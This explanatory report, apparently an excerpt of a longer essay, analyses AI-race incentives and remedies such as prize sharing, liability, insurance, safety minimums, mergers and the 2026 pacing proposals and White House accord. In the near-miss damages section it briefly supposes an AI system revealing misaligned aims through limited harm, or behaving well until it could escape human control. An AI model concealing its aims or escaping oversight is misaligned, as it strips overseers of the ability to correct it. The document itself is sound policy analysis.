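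In the two-lab example, such a promise would make the leader careful, because a lab with no rival gains nothing by going fast. Suppose the laggard has a 20 percent chance of winning if both labs go fast. Its expected prize is then 18 if it stays in the race, with a 10 percent probability of catastrophe. Helping the leader lowers that probability to 2 percent, but the laggard gives up its chance at the prize. Helping is the better choice for the laggard if L is above 225, or above about 103 if the leader gives it a tenth of the prize. Sharing the prize therefore makes a promise to assist easier to keep.

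OpenAI appears to have moved away from its promise to step aside for another project. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) reported in April that the company's new principles don't mention doing so. In those principles, published as *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he doesn't commit OpenAI to giving up the race. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards but also defended commercial competition, arguing that it drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

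The original charter was still on OpenAI's website in mid-2026, so the company hadn't clearly withdrawn the promise by then. But rivals would be unwise to rely on it, because OpenAI would decide for itself whether another project was safety-conscious enough, and a company that thinks its own methods are the safest may never find a rival that qualifies. The promise also applies only when another project is clearly ahead, and OpenAI and Anthropic recently tied for first on Epoch AI's index.

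### Changing what counts as winning

An organiser who controls the prizes can discourage long shots without sharing the money equally. One option, from Hvide, is to award the prize to the most moderate result. Suppose two competitors aim for a target and the closer one wins. If both competitors' results are centred on the target but one's spread is three times the other's, the one with the wider spread wins only 20 percent of the time. Hvide suggested this could help explain workplace norms that seem to promote mediocrity.

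Another option is to combine a prize for first place with a penalty for last place. In *Risk Taking in Contests and the Role of Carrots and Sticks*, Gilpatric (2009) found that this lets an organiser control effort and risk separately. Suppose one of three equal contestants widens the spread of its possible results from 1 to 3 while the others stay at 1. Its chances of finishing first and last both rise from 33 to 43 percent. If first place pays 100 and the others get nothing, the gamble adds about 9.5 to its expected payoff. If first place pays 50 and last place loses 50, the gamble adds nothing, because the extra wins and extra last places cancel out. Extra effort still earns as much as before, because the gap between first and last is still 100.

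Adding 50 to each of these payments gives prizes of 100, 50 and 0. A penalty for last place therefore has the same effect as a reward for everyone who avoids it. Among three or more developers, sharing a prize discourages long shots less if the worst performer also gets a share.

But neither change to the prizes would necessarily stop developers from skipping safety tests. Skipping tests moves a lab up the ranking just as working harder does, so Gilpatric's scheme rewards both. Adding a penalty for losing to the existing prize could strengthen the incentive to go fast. In the two-lab example with a winner-take-all prize, going fast is always best when L is below 359, and fining the loser 20 would raise that threshold to about 451.

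A handicap that takes away the leader's advantage removes the laggard's reason to gamble on a long shot. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, it also leads both teams to drop all precautions if they know they are now equal.

A qualifying threshold deals with safety more directly, because a project that doesn't meet it can't win. Suppose an outside test disqualifies a third of fast projects and no careful ones. Going fast against a careful rival would then yield an expected prize of 48, compared with 49 for being careful. Going fast against a fast rival would yield 40, compared with about 46 for being careful. Being careful is the better choice in both cases, even if L is zero. An imperfect test can therefore be enough to discourage risk-taking, as long as developers can't learn to pass it without making their projects safer.

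A limit on how badly a contestant can do may also help the organiser. Kim and colleagues found in a 2022 version of their paper that a suitable "stop-loss" limit on gambling would draw the maximum feasible effort from contestants. An organiser who wants quick results may prefer milder competition. Suzuki's *Competitive Problem Solving and the Optimal Prize Schemes* (2010) found that winner-take-all prizes can make people choose risky methods too often and take longer to solve a problem.

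Nobody sets all the prizes in the AI market. Customers want the most useful model and have no reason to pay extra for a moderate one. Developers in last place are already penalized by losing investors and customers, but a government would struggle to justify fining a company for having the fifth-best model. An employer can use these schemes for its own researchers, and a research funder can use them for grants. A government that buys AI systems could pay any supplier that meets a specification, instead of rewarding only the best. Qualifying thresholds are the most practical of these ideas, because a large customer or cloud provider could refuse untested models, but a developer could still sell to others or use a dangerous model internally.

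### Making the responsible developer pay

Liability changes how much a lab loses in a catastrophe, not the size of the prize. In the two-lab example, both labs lose L whichever one causes the catastrophe. Suppose instead that only the responsible lab pays, and that the only other thing either lab loses is the prize. The next table shows how large the loss or payment must be to deter risk-taking.

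| | Going fast is always best below | Being careful is always best above |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs lose, winner takes all | 359 | 1,588 |
| Both labs lose, 70–30 split | 114 | 605 |
| Responsible lab pays, winner takes all | 329 | 552 |
| Responsible lab pays, 70–30 split | 104 | 210 |

Liability makes the biggest difference when the rival is fast. A careful lab suffers from a shared loss even if its rival causes the catastrophe, but under liability it doesn't pay for its rival's mistake.

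Penalties deter a developer less when it could cause more harm than it can pay for. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay in full "judgment-proof", and the economist Steven Shavell analysed the effect on incentives in 1986. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could cause $1 trillion of harm. A test that lowers the chance of this by one percentage point saves society $10 billion on average, but saves the company only $1 billion. If the test costs $2 billion, the company will skip it.

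In the table, a lab that can pay only 100 would go fast in the winner-take-all race no matter how large the legal penalty was. A real developer might also have less to pay with after a catastrophe, because much of its value comes from the profits investors expect it to make from AI.

Tan argues that a developer may accept even a large penalty if losing the race would end its independence, so Tan recommends combining liability with prize sharing. In the earlier example from Tan's model, the penalty needed to delay deployment long enough would fall from 400 to 130 if the second player received 30 percent of AGI's value.

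### Damages for near misses

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes collecting some damages before a catastrophe happens. Tort law lets people sue for harm that others cause them. Courts normally award compensation, but they can add punitive damages to punish or deter the defendant. Weil would use punitive damages when an AI system causes limited harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe.

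Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a near miss in which an AI system reveals its misaligned aims by causing limited harm, so its developer can retrain it or shut it down. A system that understood its situation better might have behaved well until it could escape human control. Compensation for that harm would not cover the risk the developer took.

Suppose releasing a system creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion. If the release also has a 10 percent chance of causing a near miss, damages of $10 billion after each near miss would make the developer's expected payment equal the expected harm. If the chance of a near miss is only 0.1 percent, the damages would have to be $1 trillion, which the developer probably couldn't pay.

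In the discussion of his summary, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees that the proposal would work poorly if developers expected few warning shots. He also accepts that developers might prevent small, visible incidents without reducing the chance of a catastrophe. To address this, he would make damages depend heavily on whether the precautions that would have prevented the small incident would also make a catastrophe less likely.

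That answer requires courts to judge which precautions would have mattered and to estimate the probability and cost of an event that never happened. Experts disagree widely about these numbers, and each side in a lawsuit could hire experts who favoured its case. Courts could set damages ten times too high or too low. Even damages that were much too low would add some deterrence, but setting them much too high could stop useful and fairly safe projects.

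Current American law is also an obstacle. A victim generally has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and courts don't treat refraining from building the system as part of reasonable care. Weil would therefore apply strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they were careful. Courts already do this for some abnormally dangerous activities. Punitive damages would be a bigger change, because they normally require malice or recklessness, and no court has based them on harm that could have happened but didn't. Weil thinks the change is more likely to come from legislation than from courts. Legislation could also set the rules in advance, which would matter if AI advanced faster than the first lawsuits.

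Other legal scholars, including Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, want liability to have a smaller role, mainly filling gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers create risks for other people. This is a good reason to use liability, but it doesn't show that liability can work for disasters that come without a near miss and leave nobody able to sue.

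### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can replace a payment that a developer could never afford with a premium that it can afford. Suppose each of the two labs must buy cover of 600 for any catastrophe it causes, and insurers charge the expected cost. Against a careful rival, a fast lab has an 8 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and pays 48, while a careful lab has a 1 percent chance and pays 6. Going fast therefore adds 42 to the lab's premium, which is more than the 23 it would gain. Being careful also leaves the lab better off if the rival is fast.

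This works only if the insurer can tell the labs apart. If it charges them all the same premium, a lab pays nothing extra for going fast, and the insurer pays for any harm. This weakens the incentive to be careful, an effect economists call moral hazard.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, studies when insurers can do enough to overcome the weaker incentive to be careful that comes with being insured. Insurers can inspect a company, charge more for dangerous practices, refuse cover, or make the company bear part of the loss. They have sometimes paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter rules. But some have also set premiums too low to win customers, or encouraged companies to treat safety requirements as a formality and hide information. Competition between insurers could therefore weaken safety much as competition between developers does.

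Trout recommends that governments require insurance only for catastrophic risks and encourage developers to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. The insurance would have to be compulsory because a company that couldn't pay for a catastrophe has little reason to insure against one. Trout would also bar developers from meeting the requirement through an insurer they own alone. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in such policies but didn't fund the research.

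A mutual insurer would give developers a reason to check one another's safety, since each would help pay for the others' accidents. But if three developers shared every loss equally, the one responsible would pay only a third of it. The insurer would therefore need to charge riskier members more, and the members might disagree about which of them are riskier.

Finding enough money is also difficult. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests supplementing a mutual with catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. If one company still couldn't pay, the rest of the industry could share the remaining bill. The report notes that scholars disagree about punitive damages. Some propose limiting or banning them, while Weil wants to expand them. Insurers might price policies more easily without punitive damages, but they would then have less reason to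 worry about disasters too large to insure.

Weil would require developers to carry more insurance for more capable systems, both before training and before release. A developer that underestimated the danger would then have to convince a more cautious insurer before proceeding. But an insurer has no financial reason to charge for the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Near-miss damages would give it a reason to charge for such risks, if its policy covered those damages.

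### What each measure needs

The measures depend on different things, so they would fail in different circumstances.

| Measure | What others must be able to observe | Who must enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | The winner's profits | A court that the winner can't ignore |
| Promise to assist | Which developer is close to success, and how safe it is | The company that made the promise |
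| Qualifying threshold | Dangerous faults before release | A customer, cloud provider or government that can exclude a project |
| Near-miss damages | Small incidents and their link to larger dangers | Courts, probably with new legislation |
| Compulsory insurance | Differences in risk between developers | A government that can stop uninsured projects |

A windfall clause also works only if the winner can divide the prize. Money is easy to divide, but a lasting military advantage or control over other companies is not. If developers are racing for that kind of power, promises to donate profits will have little effect on the race.

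Liability and insurance can work even when the prize can't be divided, but only if someone can make the developer pay. They therefore suit commercial competition within one country better than a race between governments. They are also more useful for severe accidents that society would survive than for extinction.

Developers have the most reason to agree to share the prize before they know who will win it. Insurers and courts, however, need experience with smaller incidents to judge the danger. A government could require insurance before they have it, but the first premiums would be little more than guesses.

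## Can regulation, mergers or agreements to slow down reduce the risk?

A government can restrict what developers do to win the prize without changing the prize. It could, for example, set a minimum safety standard or limit the speed of development. Companies could also merge or agree to slow down, although competition law restricts both.

### A minimum standard of safety

A minimum safety standard lets a developer be more careful because it limits how far a rival can cut safety. Suppose the two teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model know each other's capabilities, and each considers the other's success as bad as a disaster. A leader with a capability advantage of 0.3 can't set its safety level above 0.3, because the laggard could then win by choosing a lower one. If a regulator bars any project with a safety level below 0.5, the leader can raise its own level to 0.8 and still win.

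| Leader's advantage | Disaster probability with no minimum | Disaster probability with a minimum of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

A leading team can be much safer than the rule requires because it can give up its whole advantage in capability for extra safety, while two equally capable teams do only what the rule requires.

A real regulator can't observe a project's safety level. It has to require something it can check, such as a test result or a share of computing power, and developers can respond by changing something the rule doesn't cover.

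### Why developers may respond to better safety by going faster

Safety techniques can fail to reduce the danger if developers use them to go faster. In the simplified example of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, two equal firms each spend 22 percent of their budgets on speed and the rest on safety, and the probability of catastrophe is 11 percent. If a new technique halves the danger of any split between speed and safety, both firms double their spending on speed in equilibrium. This cancels the safety gain, so AGI arrives sooner but is no safer.

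| | Share of budget spent on speed | Catastrophe probability | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 22% | 11% | 11 |
| A technique halves the danger | 44% | 11% | 11 |
| A technique removes nine tenths of the danger | 100% | 5% | 33 |
| A rule limits spending on speed to 10% | 10% | 5% | 33 |

The much better technique does lower the danger, because the firms run out of money to move into speed. They would also offset less of the benefit if each further gain in speed cost more than the last. But a limit on speed lowers the danger without any new technique and leaves both firms better off.

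Firms in this example spend money only on safety and speed, so a minimum for safety spending also limits what they can spend on speed. The labs in Gan's model also spend money on serving customers, so they could meet a higher safety minimum and still speed up by cutting that spending. A safety requirement works better if it also limits speed or if developers have no other budget to cut.

Making computing power more expensive would leave developers with less of it for both performance and safety. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager found that for equal competitors, a higher price improves safety only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does, because smaller budgets then reduce performance more than safety. They also found that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster very unlikely, but subsidising a developer that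 is only slightly more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes the race more dangerous.

### Would fewer competitors be safer?

If the two labs in the earlier example merged, the merged lab would be sure of the prize. A careful project would be worth 98 to it and a fast one 90, so it would choose the careful project even if it would lose only the prize in a catastrophe. As separate labs, they would be certain to choose careful projects only if each would lose more than 1,588 in a catastrophe.

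A merger that leaves one rival in the race has a smaller effect. Suppose two of three equal firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' example merge, combining their budgets and potential losses. The merged firm spends only 14 percent of its budget on speed, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 14 to 9 percent. The two merging firms gain about 14 each, while the third gains about 26 because it faces less danger and has a better chance of winning. Each firm would therefore prefer the other two to merge, so a merger may not happen even when all three would benefit.

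In Polborn's model, by contrast, going from three developers to two raised the probability of catastrophe from 6.1 to 6.7 percent in the example where the loser's project is also dangerous. The case for a merger that leaves two competitors is therefore weaker if losing projects can cause a catastrophe too.

Even a single developer would ignore the part of the danger that falls on outsiders. Suppose careful work costs the merged lab an extra 10, and a catastrophe would also cause outsiders 1,000 of harm. The lab would choose the fast project because its expected payoff is 90, compared with 88 for the careful one, even though being careful would spare outsiders 80 of harm on average. A monopoly removes the race but not this problem, so it would still need safety rules or liability.

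A company with a monopoly on very capable AI would also have enormous power. It could charge customers more, and a government might find it hard to regulate the only company that understood the technology. No competitor could offer a safer product or expose its mistakes.

Mergers are also unlikely to include every serious competitor. Moonshot would still be about three months behind a merged American company, and neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to let a foreign company buy one of its leading AI developers.

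### When does knowing about a rival help?

Another option is to make developers reveal more about their progress. Armstrong and colleagues warned that this can make a race more dangerous, but Emery-Xu and colleagues found that it usually makes a race safer unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft of that work, explains that disclosure helps because competitors that don't know whether they are far apart keep taking risks in case the race is close.

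During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller privately urged the American government to allow time for more calculations on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Emery and colleagues attribute the decision to go ahead partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. But they also cite Daniel Ellsberg's account that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose, so better information might not have been enough to prevent this.

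However, a large gap between competitors isn't always safe. Emery and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap increases the danger when rivals are very hostile and reduces it otherwise. A developer that dreads its rival's success may take more risks when it learns that it is far behind.

These models concern what rivals know about each other's capabilities, but developers also need to know how carefully a rival is working. In the two-lab example with L at 500, a lab should be careful only if it thinks its rival is at least 66 percent likely to be careful. Suppose its estimate is 50 percent before an outside evaluator reviews the rival's project. If the evaluator approves all careful projects and half of the fast ones, an approval raises the estimate to 67 percent, just enough for the lab to be careful. If the evaluator approves everything, the estimate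 stays at 50 percent and the lab goes fast.

If evaluators can also see unreleased models, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, they can confirm that a company is following safety rules without giving its technical secrets to rivals.

### The September pacing proposal

Amodei published a three-step plan in September 2026. First, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

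Under the plan, companies would continue to train new models but spend more time making them safe. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of more capable AI. He argues that an extra year or two of research on today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours on September 12. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI also committed to hosting outside evaluators and giving them desks, access badges and company laptops. But some technology leaders objected to the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own.

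OpenAI's commitment to evaluators is better evidence of willingness to slow down than the endorsements, because it would make a broken promise easier to detect. But a company could keep such a commitment and still develop AI as fast as before.

### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

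- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the others.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no legal requirements, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

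The audits could find problems that a company would otherwise miss. They would also help companies trust one another if rivals could see the results, but under the accord, auditors report to the company's own board. A company that finds a serious fault must still decide whether to delay a model while its rivals carry on, and the accord does nothing to reduce what it would lose by delaying.

The signatories disagree about what should follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The accord mentions that future laws might make its measures compulsory.

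### Five principles for a law

In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, describe them:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
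- **Compulsory testing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give evaluators the access that Anthropic has offered voluntarily.
- **A limit on self-improvement.** Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to develop the next one.
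- **Pacing.** Companies couldn't train or deploy more capable models without matching improvements in safety and security.

The last two principles address speed, which the accord leaves out. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security research.

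A fixed waiting period has the largest effect when AI is improving fastest. Suppose the first of five generations of AI takes six months to develop, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. All five would take less than 12 months. If companies waited 90 days after each of the first four and made no progress in the meantime, the five generations would take almost two years. With a 14-day wait, they would take about 13.5 months. The actual delay would be shorter, because companies could continue their research with older models.

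A rule that delays every company equally doesn't change who is ahead, so a careful company loses less than it would by slowing down alone. Amodei argues that voluntary action isn't enough because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Suppose six labs each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if they are careful and a 10 percent chance if they are fast. The probability of at least one catastrophe is 11 percent if all six are careful, 19 percent if one is fast and 47 percent if all are fast. One fast lab adds considerable risk, but the total stays much lower if the other five remain careful. The greater danger may be that they speed up in response.

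Amodei wants these rules to apply alongside existing liability. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter rules in most areas, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but the public affairs professor Steven Cohen told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation they pass. Supporters would then need enough Republican votes to override the veto.

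### Would the rules protect the leading companies?

Critics think the leading companies want rules that would keep them ahead. A small company may struggle to pay for audits that a large one can afford, and a slowdown gives the leaders time to earn money from existing products. Parekh writes that Amodei's proposed law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, which would spare small companies the costs, but not a challenger about to catch up.

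A limit on speed can benefit the companies and still make everyone safer, so the charge of self-interest, though plausible, doesn't show whether the rules would work. A better test is whether the companies accept the parts that go against their interests, such as giving the government power to block their models.

Karpf doubts that evaluators can stay independent if companies invite them in voluntarily. He argues that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires them and can impose large fines. He also argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth of what the company's staff earn will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the failed energy company. This is a strong objection to voluntary evaluators but a weaker one to Amodei's November proposal, which would make them a legal requirement. Even then, the law would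 have to specify who chooses and pays them.

Others object that Anthropic is still speeding up the race it wants to slow. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that when Anthropic competes for the lead to set an example on safety, it encourages rivals to copy its pursuit of superintelligence as well as its safety work. He doesn't think this is worthwhile, because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low.

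### The antitrust problem

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer customers. An agreement to slow AI development could have that effect, even if its purpose was safety. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.

Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged harm to paying subscribers. The plaintiffs would have to show that the companies actually agreed, and the continued release of new models may make that harder.

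Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. The administration calls the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies are trying to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Antitrust specialists also seem wary of an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of unnamed experts and found that most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that reduce competition. Another argued that the law may not allow a court to excuse an agreement's harm to competition on the grounds that the agreement makes people safer. The Chamber is a business group and didn't conduct a representative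 survey, so its results are better evidence of the range of arguments than of how common each view is.

Some cooperation is possible without an antitrust exemption. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. They could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, as several of the Chamber's experts suggested. Sharing a method for detecting dangerous behaviour should be easier to defend than agreeing on release dates. But limits on speed, which have the largest benefits in the models, are also the hardest to defend in court.

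Legislation could avoid much of this problem, because companies can obey a legally required waiting period without making an agreement with one another. Such a law would also bind a company that preferred to keep racing.

### Rivals abroad

An American law can't slow a Chinese developer directly. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two of research, but that would be difficult because a domestic slowdown that long could use up the entire lead.

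Amodei proposes slowing China's progress at the same time. In his November essay, Stanton reports, he said the United States should combine domestic regulation with strong export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He also wants to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, protect American models from theft and crack down on distillation. These measures could lengthen America's lead, but they might also make China less willing to join an agreement. If Chinese developers rely heavily on copying, a slowdown in America would slow them too, though probably by less.

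If the United States is determined to stay ahead of China, the size of its lead limits how long it can safely slow down alone. A single 90-day wait before using a new model for research might be shorter than the lead, but repeating the wait for each new model could add up to more than the lead. A longer slowdown would require either China's cooperation or much more effective controls on its access to chips.

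The two governments have taken a small step towards cooperation. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House efforts to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help both countries respond to an accident, but neither could use it to check how fast the other was developing AI or whether the other had skipped safety tests.
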